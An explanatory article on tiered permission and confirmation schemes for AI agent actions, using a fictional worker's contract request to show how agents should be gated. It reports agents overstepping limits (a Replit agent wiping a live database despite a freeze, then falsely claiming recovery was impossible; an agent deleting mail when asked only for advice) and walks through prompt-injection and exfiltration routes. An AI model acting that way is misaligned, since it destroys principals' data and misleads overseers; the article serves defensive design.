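# Tiered authorization for AI agent actions: permission and confirmation for reading, drafting, sending, deleting and administering

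## What an agent action is and who can authorize it

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence model that carries out a task by operating other software, usually over many steps. Agents read mail, write drafts, send messages, delete files and change account settings for the people they work for. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes how an agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input. A chatbot, by contrast, stops after answering a question. An agent given the receipts from an employee's business trip transcribes each photograph, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses an expense category and files the claim, without anyone directing the individual steps.

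An agent's authority comes from its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Tiered authorization sorts the agent's possible actions into tiers and gives each tier a default permission and a required control. Commercial products already offer a simple form of this. Anthropic lets users set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so a user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

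### From model output to effect

A language model on its own produces output and nothing else. To have an effect, the output has to pass through ordinary software around the model. This software is the harness, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the loop, the tools, the guardrails and the management of the model's context as parts of it. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, breaks the exchange between application and model into five steps:

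1. The application sends the model the user's request, together with a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a set of arguments.
2. The model returns a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with particular arguments. A call to an email tool, for instance, contains an address and the text of the message.
3. The application runs its own code with those arguments.
4. The application sends the result back to the model.
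5. The model writes a final answer or returns further tool calls.

Nothing outside the exchange changes until the third step. In its current guide to agents that operate a screen, OpenAI warns developers that the status "completed" means the model has finished generating a call, and that the application still has to execute it. An older version of the guide, *Computer use*, compares the harness to the hands on the keyboard and mouse.

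For most office tasks, the harness then contacts a service, such as a mail provider or a file store, and presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that ties the request to an account. The service checks the credential and carries out the operation. It delivers an email from the account the same way whether the account holder or a model chose the recipient.

Software can stop a call at several places along this path. The earliest is before the model runs, when an application can leave the delete tool off the list. This control is coarse because any tool that stays on the list keeps all its capabilities. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes six places to check the call itself.

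| Where the check sits | What it can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | The tool's name and arguments | Calls that reach the tool by another route |
| In the software that runs the agent's steps | The task, the earlier steps, work handed to other agents | Anything outside that one framework |
| In a wrapper around a single tool | The tool's arguments | Side effects hidden inside the tool |
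| At a gateway in front of the services | The object, the operation and the details in the credential | The task, and whether untrusted text led to the call |
| At the boundary of an isolated computer environment | Files, network connections, processes | Whether the user wanted this particular email |
| Inside the service | The resource and the operation | Often everything about the request except who holds the credential |

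A check close to the model has the most information about the task but the least power to enforce a refusal, and the reverse is true of a check inside the service. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several of these places. They also say that a model's choice to call a tool is not an authorization decision, and that an instruction in the prompt ("ask before sending") does not enforce anything. They acknowledge that training reduces how often models propose unauthorized actions, but a trained model's compliance is still probabilistic, while a check outside the model can refuse every time.

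### Ability, authorization and confirmation

Capability, authorization and confirmation are easy to confuse when an agent's call reaches a service. The agent is capable of an action if its credential permits it, and authorized if the principal allowed it. Confirmation means that someone asked for approval again just before the action. Each can occur without the other two.

A neighbour keeps a family's spare key to water the plants. The key also opens the study, so the neighbour is able to read the letters on the desk, but the family never gave permission for that and won't be asked to confirm it first.

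A manager tells a new employee to close a former supplier's account. The manager has the right to give this instruction, so the employee is authorized to close the account, but cannot do it yet because their login does not give them access to the accounts system. No confirmation screen has appeared either.

A confirmation protects the principal only if the principal gives it. For example, a man phones a hotel to cancel a room that his colleague booked and wants to keep. The clerk reads the booking back and asks whether he is sure. He says yes, but he has no authority to cancel the room. The hotel's software also blocks the cancellation, because it doesn't allow changes on the day of arrival.

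The harmful mistake with agents is usually to confuse what an agent is able to do with what it is authorized to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a case from inside the company in which an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions, stopped it. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* describe a July 2025 incident with a worse outcome on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs software. The user had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent still held credentials for the live database and ran a destructive command that erased records of about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. It then falsely told the user that recovery was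 impossible. No software between the agent and the database enforced the freeze.

A well-formed call is not evidence of authorization. UT Austin separates four questions about a request to publish grades through a course tool: whether the request contains every required field, such as the students' identifiers; whether the course and the students exist; whether this agent may publish grades at all; and whether a person accepted exactly these scores for exactly these recipients. A request can pass any of these tests and fail the next one. Proof of identity is even weaker evidence of authorization. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a service can verify which agent sent a request without establishing whether the agent may perform that action for that person. An ordinary permission to send email does not specify a recipient or a task.

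### Who holds the authority

Surapani and colleagues use the word "principal" to include agents and tools, but they hold that legitimate authority comes from the human user, so every later action should trace back to something the user delegated and stay within it. The operator, which sits between the user and the agent, is the organisation that deploys the agent, chooses its tools and issues its credentials. It can forbid an action that a user requests, and it may also expose a tool that a particular user has no right to use. Many actions at work therefore require an employee's instruction, but that instruction alone is not always enough.

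The main agent may also give part of a job to a sub-agent, and authority should shrink at each handover. A sub-agent summarizing a document doesn't need permission to edit it. Often nothing enforces this reduction, because the main agent passes on a short task description that leaves out the limits.

### Three controls

A direct request is an instruction written by the principal that asks for the action itself. "Tell Sam the meeting has moved to three" is a direct request for a message. "Keep the team informed" states a goal that a message might serve, but leaves the agent to choose what to send, when and to whom. A direct request authorizes only what its words cover.

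Preview with confirmation happens later, after the agent has made a tool call. The harness holds the call, shows exactly what it will do (the full address, the text, the list of files), and runs it only after the principal approves that specific action. Its main use is to expose inferred arguments, which are values the agent chose and the principal did not state. The principal can often spot a wrong guess at a glance when the model cannot. The method fails if the preview leaves out the doubtful value or the principal approves without reading it.

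Backend authorization is a check in the harness or in the service itself that the model's output cannot change. For example, a mail system can block messages to addresses outside the company, whatever the agent writes. Such a check limits what the agent can do to something closer to what the principal allowed, but it can't determine what the principal meant. If two colleagues share a first name and the rule permits mail to both, the check won't stop the agent from emailing the wrong one.

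### Four ways an authorized agent goes wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the automated reviewer in the company's coding agent, lists four reasons an agent with legitimate access might take a dangerous action.

The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal and is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up "old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. Anthropic considers overeager behaviour hard to catch because the agent's reasoning looks like ordinary problem-solving.

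The agent may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. It may take a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own. Another case in the log could be seen as either a mistake or overeagerness. A user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to another person.

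In prompt injection, an outsider plants text in a page, message or file to make the agent follow that text instead of its principal. In Anthropic's example, an email in the user's inbox tells the agent to forward the last ten messages to a stranger's address. Surapani and colleagues describe a longer chain, in which a user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox and one of the messages contains text requesting a payment. The agent hands the task to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the job was read-only, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Security researchers call the general pattern the confused deputy, in which a program with real authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

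Finally, the model may be misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the engineering post that it did not see this in practice. After Claude models broke into real systems during misconfigured security tests, Anthropic reported recklessness and biased reasoning, but no goals beyond the assigned task.

The list draws on one company's experience with a coding agent, and the post does not report how often each cause occurs. The remedy in all four cases is to block the action, so a check on the tool call can work without identifying the cause. The choice of check still depends on the cause. For example, a person who reads a preview may notice an honest mistake about a recipient, but a service that checks only the credential will not detect it.

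### Priya's request

Priya, a fictional office worker, has an AI agent that can use her mailbox, calendar and shared drive. She writes to it, "Sort out the Harlow contract. Tell Alex we accept the new date, and clear out the old drafts." She knows two people called Alex, and some of the drafts belong to a colleague.

The agent can begin by searching Priya's mail and opening the contract. But each call that changes something needs exact values that she did not give. An email needs an address, and she gave only a first name. The text needs a date, and she wrote "the new date", which may be in her correspondence. A delete call needs a list of files, and she described them only as "old". "Clear out" could mean deleting the drafts or archiving them, and "sort out the Harlow contract" doesn't specify an action.

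Priya's credentials don't settle any of this. The mail service will deliver to either Alex. If she has editing rights over the whole shared folder, the drive may let the assistant delete her colleague's drafts as well as her own, though permission to edit a colleague's file doesn't obviously include permission to delete it. The documents could also contain text that someone outside the company wrote to steer an agent. If the assistant asks about every search and every file, Priya will be left with most of the work she wanted it to do. But if it guesses whenever her request is unclear, it may send the acceptance to the wrong Alex and delete drafts her colleague still needs.

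## Sorting actions into read, draft, send, delete and admin tiers

Priya's agent should be able to search her mail without asking but stop before it writes to the wrong Alex. The harness can support both behaviors if it sorts the agent's calls by what each could do and applies a different control to each class. Five tiers cover most office work: read, draft, send, delete and admin.

### Five properties that decide a tier

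Reversibility is the most obvious property to sort actions by. If the agent gives a file the wrong name, the user can change it back in seconds, but nobody can take back an email that a client has already read.

It matters whether others can see the result of an action, because people act on what they see. Only Priya sees a wrong date in an unsent draft, but if the message is sent, Harlow may rebook its staff, and a correction an hour later won't undo the phone calls already made.

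Reach is the number of people, records or systems that an action affects. A single delete call can remove one file or, if it uses a filter, thousands.

The harm from a disclosure depends on how sensitive the data is. Sensitive data, in OpenAI's guidance for agents that operate a screen, includes contact details, browsing history, government identifiers, biometrics, passwords, one-time codes, precise location, and legal, medical and financial information.

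Finally, an action may change what can be done later, and admin operations rank highest here. An API key lets a program use an account without a person logging in. It keeps working after the agent's task has ended, and whoever holds it may be able to read, send and delete. Sharing a folder can also expose files that colleagues add to it later. The extreme case is an agent changing its own permissions. If it can switch "delete" from "needs approval" to "always allow", one call removes the confirmation from every later deletion.

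Admin operations can look harmless on the other four properties. Creating a key, for example, destroys nothing, sends no message and takes one click to reverse. A scheme that ranks actions only by reversibility will therefore rank it too low.

### The five tiers

| Tier | Examples | Default permission | Required control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Search mail, open a contract, list calendar events | Runs by default within the task | A credential limited to the data the task needs |
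| Draft | Write an unsent email, add a private calendar event, rename the principal's own file | Runs by default within the task | The principal can see the change and undo it |
| Send | Email a client, post a comment, submit a form, make a payment | Needs a direct request | Preview of the recipient and content, then confirmation |
| Delete | Move a file to the trash, purge it, delete messages in bulk | Needs a direct request that identifies what to delete | Preview of the exact items, then confirmation; also backend authorization if the deletion is permanent or large |
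| Admin | Change sharing settings, create a key, assign a role, install software, change the agent's own permissions | Off unless a principal with the right to make the change asks for it | Confirmation and backend authorization; the principal personally changes passwords and the agent's permissions |

The send tier covers anything that reaches other people, including payments and edits that colleagues can see. Delete ranks above send because the worst deletions destroy the only copy of something. This order is partly a convention, since sending an email is harder to undo than moving a file to the trash. In ordinary cases the order makes little difference, because both tiers require a preview and a confirmation.

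### Where published schemes disagree

*Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026), a paper about small language models that run on a user's device and hand difficult steps to a larger model, sorts tool calls into four levels. R0 covers reads, such as a calendar search. R1 covers reversible changes with little impact, such as writing an unsent draft, creating a private calendar event or renaming a file in the user's own workspace. R2 covers actions that are visible to outsiders or affect money or privacy, such as emailing someone outside the organisation or sharing a file with them. R3 covers destructive or hard-to-reverse actions, including permanent deletion, bulk deletion of email and cancelling a meeting organised by an outside party.

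UT Austin teaches five tiers for software that acts without a person watching, each with a default control. Observation and local reversible work, such as editing a private working copy of code, run automatically. Shared reversible work, such as a draft proposal to change a project's code, also goes ahead, but the system notifies people. A person must approve the exact effect of emails, grades and software releases. Deleting data or replacing a root key, the most powerful credential in a system, requires by default either approval by two people or a "break-glass" procedure, an emergency route with stronger identity checks, logging and a later review.

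OpenAI sorts actions by how the user must take part.

| OpenAI's level | Actions |
|---|---|
| Hand-off: the user takes over | The last step of a password change; getting past a safety barrier in a browser or website, such as an HTTPS warning or a paywall |
| Always confirm at the time of the action | Deleting local or cloud data; changing account permissions, sharing settings or lasting access such as API keys; solving CAPTCHAs; installing or running newly downloaded software, scripts, extensions or browser-console code; sending, posting, submitting or otherwise representing the user to outsiders; subscribing to notifications or unsubscribing; confirming financial transactions; changing local settings such as the VPN, operating-system security or the computer's password; taking medical-care actions |
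| Pre-approval can be enough | Signing in to a website that the user named; agreeing to a browser's permission requests; getting through an age check; clicking past another party's "are you sure?" warnings; file uploads; file moves and renames; entering code the model wrote into tools or operating systems; transmitting sensitive data for a specific use the user approved |

For actions in the last row, OpenAI wants the agent to ask the user for confirmation just before acting, unless the user's initial prompt explicitly allows the action.

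The schemes differ most on deletion. By default, UT Austin requires a second person or an emergency procedure, while OpenAI lets the user confirm alone, as they would for sending an email. Much of this difference comes from the settings, since a company can require two engineers to approve the deletion of a live database, but the owner of a private mailbox usually has no second person to ask. OpenAI's rule also covers every deletion of local or cloud data, however small, whereas Younesi's examples for R3 are permanent, recurring or bulk actions.

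UT Austin, OpenAI and Younesi do not give admin operations a tier of their own. UT Austin groups the root key with deleted data. OpenAI puts permissions and keys in the same level as emails and deletions, and reserves the hand-off for the last step of a password change and for safety barriers. Younesi rates giving an outsider view-only access to a file at R2, the same as sending an external email. That rating fits a test environment with calendar, email, file and search tools, but it overlooks that an email recipient has only the version that was sent, while someone with access to a shared file can also read later versions. This is a reason to put sharing settings in the admin tier, even when they affect a single file.

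The schemes also disagree about whether the user's request should affect how an action is classified. Younesi and UT Austin classify an action by its effect, whatever the user requested. OpenAI's third level depends on the initial prompt, so the same file upload may need confirmation after one prompt but not after another. OpenAI is not fully consistent, because its list requires confirmation for every message to a third party, while a sample instruction for developers lets an agent post or send data without asking if the user gave narrow, specific consent at the start. The list is the safer rule for email, because consent at the start can't cover a recipient or a sentence that the agent chooses later.

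An "are you sure?" warning on a website is often the last screen before a deletion, so pre-approval to accept such warnings should not replace the separate confirmation that OpenAI requires for deleting data. An upload to a public site both uploads a file and posts it, so the stricter of OpenAI's rules for uploading and posting should apply.

There is little evidence that any of these boundaries reduces harm. OpenAI and UT Austin publish theirs as guidance, without measurements. Younesi used the levels as one input to a rule for when the small model hands over a step, and tested the rule on 52 single-step tasks. The small model made a wrong R2 call in 8 tasks when acting alone and in 2 with the handover rule. When Younesi removed the risk levels but kept the same number of handovers, task success did not change and wrong R2 calls rose from 2 to 3, too small a difference to show a benefit.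 He describes the levels as a research annotation, not an authorization policy.

### Classifying the call instead of the tool

A tool's name doesn't reliably indicate its tier because the arguments can completely change the effect. Younesi therefore assigns the level to the whole call, including its arguments. A narrow read belongs at R0, but the same tool may belong at R2 or R3 when its arguments request broader access, such as a bulk export.

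Actions are especially hard to sort by name when an agent operates a screen, because the name doesn't show the consequence. OpenAI's computer tool can request a click, a double click, a drag, a scroll, a key press, typed text, a mouse movement, a pause or a screenshot. A click can open a message or send it, depending on which button is under the pointer.

Tools that run code are harder still to sort, because one script can search a mailbox, send twenty messages and delete the originals in a single call to a tool named "run code". OpenAI advises developers to enforce permissions inside the functions that the script can use and in the environment where it runs. The harness then checks each message sent as a separate action.

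Even a tool call's complete arguments may not reveal its purpose. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, gives the example of permission to read email. An agent can use that permission to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, which could give someone control of another account. Both tasks may begin with the same kind of search.

Shi and colleagues go further and argue that no program can determine in advance whether an arbitrary agent will stay within a fixed set of permissions. Their proof uses an agent that simulates another program and carries out a forbidden deletion only if that program eventually stops. A perfect checker would therefore have to solve the halting problem, which no general method can do. The result applies only to judging arbitrary agents before they run, so a harness can still refuse a particular delete call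 when it arrives. The email example is more useful for designing tiers because it shows why a permanent low-risk label on "read email" is unsafe.

### Hard cases

A bulk export with large reach or sensitive data belongs in the send tier at least, even if the file first goes to the principal's own drive. The export is nominally a read because it leaves every record in place. But exporting a customer list puts thousands of names and addresses in a new file, outside whatever controls protected the original, and nobody can recall that file if it leaves the organisation. A search that returns three messages about Harlow stays in the read tier.

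Opening a web page can disclose data too. A web address may contain values after the page's name, such as a patient's surname in a search, and the browser sends them to the site when it requests the page. OpenAI counts a visit to an address that embeds sensitive data as transmission. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider can plant an instruction for the agent to open the outsider's page with text from the inbox appended to the address, then read that text in the site's records. A harness that approves every "open page" call as a read would allow this. Such a call belongs in the send tier, with the site as its recipient.

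Where an agent writes a draft determines who can see it. Text in Priya's own drafts folder reaches nobody. OpenAI treats typing sensitive data into a third party's form as transmission and wants confirmation before the typing starts. This caution is justified because a web page can save or transmit each character as it appears. Text in a shared document may likewise reach colleagues as the agent types it. UT Austin's rule for shared reversible work, which calls for notice but not prior approval, suits a team that expects rough drafts in a common workspace. For an assistant that writes in someone's name, the draft tier should be limited to places that only the principal can see, so a paragraph in a document that Harlow can open belongs in the send tier.

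Moving a file to the trash and permanently purging it both remove it from view, but a trashed file can be restored for a period that depends on the service. Younesi places permanent deletion at R3 and does not rate a move to the trash. OpenAI's lists can be read two ways, since a developer could treat a move to the trash as a deletion, which always needs confirmation, or as a move, which pre-approval can cover. It is safer to put both actions in the delete tier and reserve backend authorization for purges and large batches, because even a trashed file is unavailable to a colleague who needs it until someone restores it.

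A single argument can change a calendar edit's tier. Younesi puts a private event at R1, a rescheduled meeting that notifies its attendees at R2, and the deletion of a recurring event at R3. With such a deletion, the agent may remove the whole series when the user meant only one occurrence. Moving a meeting back to its old time is easy, but by then the guests have read the notice and some have rearranged their day. If the agent leaves the notification setting out of the call, the service will apply its own default. Unless the harness has that default on record, it should treat the edit as one that notifies guests.

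### How labels get assigned

Developers can label tools by hand. Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the documentation for the agent product Work, divides each connected service's functions into read-only functions, which retrieve information, and interactive functions, which create, update, delete, send or post it. By default, Work stops for approval before any action that changes something in a connected service, such as sending an email, creating a calendar event or editing a shared page. Users can set any function to "always allow".

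Two groups are easy to understand, but they put adding a comment and deleting a customer record together. The switch also applies to the function rather than to each call, so approving one small update also approves a broad one made through the same function. Mistral recognizes this problem and advises users to keep manual approval for deletions and for broad updates that lack a filter.

Younesi also assigned labels by hand, using fixed rules set before the test. He did not rely on the model's output alone for any risk label, and he does not treat the model's confidence as authorization. These precautions make sense in any harness, because a model that has misclassified a shared folder as private will probably also rate deleting it as low-risk.

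Keyword rules take less work when there are many tools. Tatsat and Shater (2026), two researchers at the bank Barclays, used them in *Beyond the Black Box* to label 968 tools from a set of recorded agent tasks. They wanted to train a classifier to predict the risk of a model's next tool call from the model's internal activity. The rules put 920 tools in the low tier (lookups and searches), 27 in the medium tier (contained writes) and 21 in the high tier (authentication, outbound messages and dangerous execution).

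Tatsat and Shater call their scheme heuristic, and it seems to label some tools inconsistently. It rates "run-code" medium and "python_exec" high, although the names suggest much the same ability. A keyword rule also can't distinguish looking up one record from exporting all of them when both go through the same tool.

Tatsat and Shater's results also give reason for caution about predicting the labels with a classifier. For one of the two models they studied, the classifier agreed with the keyword labels on 90.3% of tool calls in data it had not seen. Because most calls were low-risk, labeling every call "low" would have scored 88.8%. Of the 69 calls with a high label, the classifier marked 17 as low. On a different benchmark, its agreement fell to 46.6%. They point out that tools and prompts vary between environments, and that risk labels may not carry over. These figures measure agreement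 with keyword labels, so they don't show how often a call would have caused harm.

### Labels that tools supply for themselves

A tool's developer can also declare its properties. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of an agent application that connects to it. Servers can attach labels called annotations to their tools, and the MCP project's post on these annotations explains four optional hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

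| Hint | What it tells the client | Value when the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | False |
| destructiveHint | Whether its changes may destroy something instead of only adding to it | True |
| idempotentHint | Whether a client can safely repeat the same call | False |
| openWorldHint | Whether the tool deals with outside parties or systems | True |

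A client that follows the pessimistic defaults assumes that an unlabelled tool makes changes, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. Many servers supply no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

The project published this account in March 2026. The latest revision of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), is dated 28 July 2026, and the first item in its list of major changes is the removal of sessions. The protocol's interest group on annotations also lists these four hints as the current set and counts six proposals for changes.

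Clients most commonly use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, which they may skip for a tool marked read-only, while showing a warning for one marked destructive. This works only if the client has reason to trust the server. The protocol doesn't ensure that hints are true, so a malicious server can mark a tool read-only even though it deletes the user's files. An honest developer can also set a hint wrongly. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. The project decided to treat every annotation as a hint and let clients decide how much weight to give it, based on what they know of the server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference page for one of the project's programming kits, is stricter and states that clients should never base decisions about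 tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

A company can reasonably base policy on hints from servers it runs itself. A harness should never let a hint from an unknown server lower a tool's tier. Letting a hint raise the tier is less dangerous, because a server's operator gains little by exaggerating the danger of its own tool, but the stricter rule forbids that too. According to the MCP project, most clients do not distinguish between known and unknown servers and treat any installed server as trusted.

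Even accurate hints can't sort every action into the five tiers. No hint marks an admin operation. For example, a tool that creates an API key only adds something, so its developer could truthfully set destructiveHint to false. The hints also describe the tool as a whole, before anyone knows the arguments, so they can't distinguish a calendar edit that notifies no one from one that notifies forty guests. The interest group is considering whether clients should evaluate some annotations at the time of the call.

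The risk of an action also depends on what else the agent can do, and the MCP project gives email search as an example. Simon Willison, a software developer, uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. An attacker who controls some of that content may be able to trick the agent into sending the data out. Researchers demonstrated the danger with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that ran code on the user's computer. A harness can raise the tier of outbound calls once the agent has read untrusted text, even if each tool's own label stays the same.

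### Unknown and mixed calls

A call with several effects belongs in the highest tier that any of them falls under. If one call sends Priya's acceptance and deletes the earlier drafts, it belongs in the delete tier, and the preview must show both the message and the drafts. The harness should also meet the lower tier's requirements, because a confirmation that mentions only the drafts would not let Priya check the recipient. Where possible, the developer should split such a tool in two so that Priya can accept one effect and refuse the other.

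When a call's effect is unknown, it takes the highest tier that its credential and environment allow. If a general code tool runs with Priya's full credentials, this rule puts every script in the admin tier, which would make the agent nearly useless. It is better to limit what the scripts can do. A script in an isolated environment without credentials or a network connection can't send mail or change a role, so the harness can safely give it a lower tier.

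The harness also has to add up the reach of an agent's actions across calls, because deleting 300 files one at a time has the same effect as one bulk deletion. For a group of screen actions, OpenAI advises stopping before the first one that needs confirmation, so the safe steps before it can still run.

These rules classify the calls that Priya's agent might make.

| Possible call | Tier | Reason |
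|---|---|---|
| Search her mailbox for "Harlow" | Read | Narrow, and changes nothing |
| Open the contract on the shared drive | Read | The text may contain planted instructions, so later outbound calls need more care |
| Write the acceptance in her own drafts folder | Draft | Only Priya can see it |
| Email the acceptance to one of the two Alexes | Send | The address and the date are inferred arguments |
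| Write the acceptance as a comment on the shared contract | Send | Everyone with access can read it |
| Move her old drafts from the shared folder to an archive | Send | Colleagues who use the folder will see the change |
| Move those drafts to the trash | Delete | She can probably restore them, but they disappear from the folder |
| Purge every file with "draft" in its name | Delete | Permanent, wide in reach and likely to include her colleague's work |
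| Give Alex access to the contract folder | Admin | Alex could also open files that people add later |

"Clear out the old drafts" could mean archiving them, which belongs in the send tier, or moving them to the trash, which belongs in the delete tier. The agent can search for the files and list them before it settles which the user meant. The agent might also reasonably decide that sorting out the contract requires giving Alex access to the folder, but the call that grants access would still belong in the admin tier.

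## What counts as the user's permission

Sending, deleting and administering all require a direct request, so the harness needs a rule for which text in a session can contain one. By the time Priya's agent is ready to email Alex, her message is two sentences among many pages of search results, contract clauses, emails from Harlow and the agent's own notes. A language model receives all this as one stream of text, and much of it is worded as instructions.

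### Only the principal's instructions authorize

An action is authorized only if the user's own instructions cover it. In its guide to agents that operate a screen, OpenAI tells developers to treat text the user typed in the prompt as valid intent, even when the request is risky. Text in web pages, PDFs, emails, calendar invitations, chats and tool outputs never counts as permission by itself, however urgent it sounds. Anthropic instructs the automated reviewer in its coding agent to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

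OpenAI's rule guards against outsiders who plant instructions in text the agent reads, while Anthropic's mainly guards against the agent acting on its own initiative. A harness needs both, because a filter that blocks every planted instruction would still let the agent email the wrong person when the user has two contacts named Alex.

The instruction must also ask for the action. Anthropic's reviewer treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks her agent which messages in her work inbox could be archived or deleted. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of promotional emails. Emily lost nothing important, but her request for advice authorized the agent only to read her mail.

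Users can also give permission in advance through settings, such as "always allow" for calendar searches. A setting sometimes conflicts with a later message, and Zhang and colleagues list such conflicts among the situations that lead agents to overstep. The agent should follow whichever allows less until the user resolves the conflict.

### Permission and information

An agent can use facts from text that cannot authorize its actions. For example, it can get Alex's address from a contact list, but the list doesn't give it permission to write to him.

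| Text in the session | Can it authorize an action? | What it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own message | Yes, for what its words cover | Names, dates, limits |
| A document the user pasted | Only if the user's message tells the agent to follow it | Facts, and what its author wants |
| A web page or an email | No | Facts, and what its author wants |
| A tool result | No | Records such as addresses, owners and dates |
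| The agent's plan | No | The steps the agent intends to take |
| The agent's draft | No, though the user can approve it | Exact wording for the user to read |
| The agent's summary of earlier turns | No | A pointer to what the user wrote |
| An instruction to a sub-agent | Only as far as the user's request behind it | The sub-agent's task and its limits |

A pasted document is the easiest of these to misjudge because the user put it there. Suppose Priya pastes an email in which Harlow asks for the signed contract to be sent to a new address. If she adds only "see below", the request is still Harlow's, but if she adds "please do what they ask", it becomes her own instruction. Her permission covers only what she could see in the email, so it doesn't extend to an instruction to attach the whole folder written in white text on a white background.

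In long tasks, the harness compresses earlier turns to save space, and the summary can drop a condition the user set. Priya might write "tell Alex we accept once legal has agreed", and the summary might keep only "tell Alex we accept". Zhang and colleagues describe similar situations in which an expired instruction from an earlier exchange still seems to apply, or the agent reads so much material that it loses a limit it read near the start. To prevent this, the harness can store the user's messages word for word and check tool calls against them instead of the summary.

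A sub-agent gets its instructions from the main agent instead of the user. As Anthropic points out, any task then looks fully authorized to the sub-agent. If the main agent writes "email the acceptance to Alex Chen", the sub-agent can't detect that Priya never mentioned Chen. Anthropic's reviewer therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while it is still recognizable as the agent's choice. The harness could also pass Priya's original words along with the task.

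Silence and automatic replies don't count as permission either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes the results of the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the model in simulated security exercises. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes it went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these runs, its reasoning shows that it had recognized the messages as automated. OpenAI says in its announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, that if the user of its coding product doesn't answer a question, Astra continues on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. Continuing this way is reasonable for reads and private drafts, but the harness should never let a send, delete or admin call run because a question timed out.

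### Why an agent's own output cannot authorize it

The argument against counting plans, drafts and guesses as permission has four steps.

1. An agent's authority to act for the principal comes from the principal.
2. An instruction carries that authority because it expresses a decision the principal made.
3. A plan, a draft or a guessed recipient records a decision the agent made.
4. The agent's output therefore adds nothing to what the principal already authorized. If the original request covered the action, the draft isn't needed as authority. If the request didn't cover it, the draft can't extend it.

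A harness that ignores this lets the agent approve itself, so the approval repeats any errors in the choice it was supposed to check. It can also make a guess look like a fact. Priya's agent searches her contacts and finds Alex Chen, who works at Harlow, and Alex Moreno, who works in her own finance team. It picks Chen because his name is in more of the recent emails, and puts his address in the draft. Twenty steps later the harness compresses the session, and the summary reads "User wants the acceptance sent to Alex Chen." The agent hasn't lied, but its next tool call now seems to follow a direct request from Priya, who never chose between the two.

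The third step is debatable because a draft partly reflects the user's request. Priya decided that somebody called Alex should hear that the new date is acceptable. She authorized those parts of the draft in her message, but not the rest, so it makes more sense to check each value in a call separately than to accept or reject the whole call.

An agent's prediction that Priya would agree is different from her agreement, even if the agent knows her well enough to pick the right Alex 99 times out of 100. Priya has to deal with the consequences of the one email in 100 that goes to the wrong Alex. The agent can still use its prediction to put the likelier Alex first when it asks her.

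Once the user has read a draft, it determines what their approval covers. If Priya reads the message and its address and replies "send it", her reply authorizes sending that message to that address. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from what its reviewer reads, so that a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier" can't influence the decision.

### The confused deputy

Third-party text can turn an agent into a confused deputy. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 to describe a fault in a compiler. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it stored usage statistics. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the debugging output overwrote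 the billing records.

The compiler had two sources of authority, its own and its user's, and no way to record which one applied to a given file name. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Users can supply only tokens they already hold, so they can't direct the compiler to a file they aren't allowed to use.

An AI agent is in a worse position than the compiler, which received file names and source code separately. The agent finds data, names and commands mixed together in the same text. Suppose an email in the Harlow thread contains the line "Alex has a new address, please use this one from now on." If the agent copies the address into a send call, the mail service accepts Priya's credential and delivers the message. To prevent this, the harness needs a record of where the address came from, because neither the credential nor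 the call contains that information.

### Labelling each argument

A harness can record that information by attaching a label to every argument of a tool call.

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Stated | The user typed the value, or it follows from the user's words without any choice, as "tomorrow" gives a date |
| Looked up | The user described the thing, and a record that outsiders cannot edit contains exactly one match |
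| Inferred | The agent chose among several candidates, interpreted a vague word or made up the value |
| Third-party | The value comes from text that somebody other than the user wrote |

The procedure runs each time the agent makes a call above the read tier.

1. Find the words in which the user asks for this action. If there are none, the call stops here.
2. List every argument, including copied recipients, notification settings and other defaults that the service will fill in.
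3. Replace variables and patterns with the actual values they stand for.
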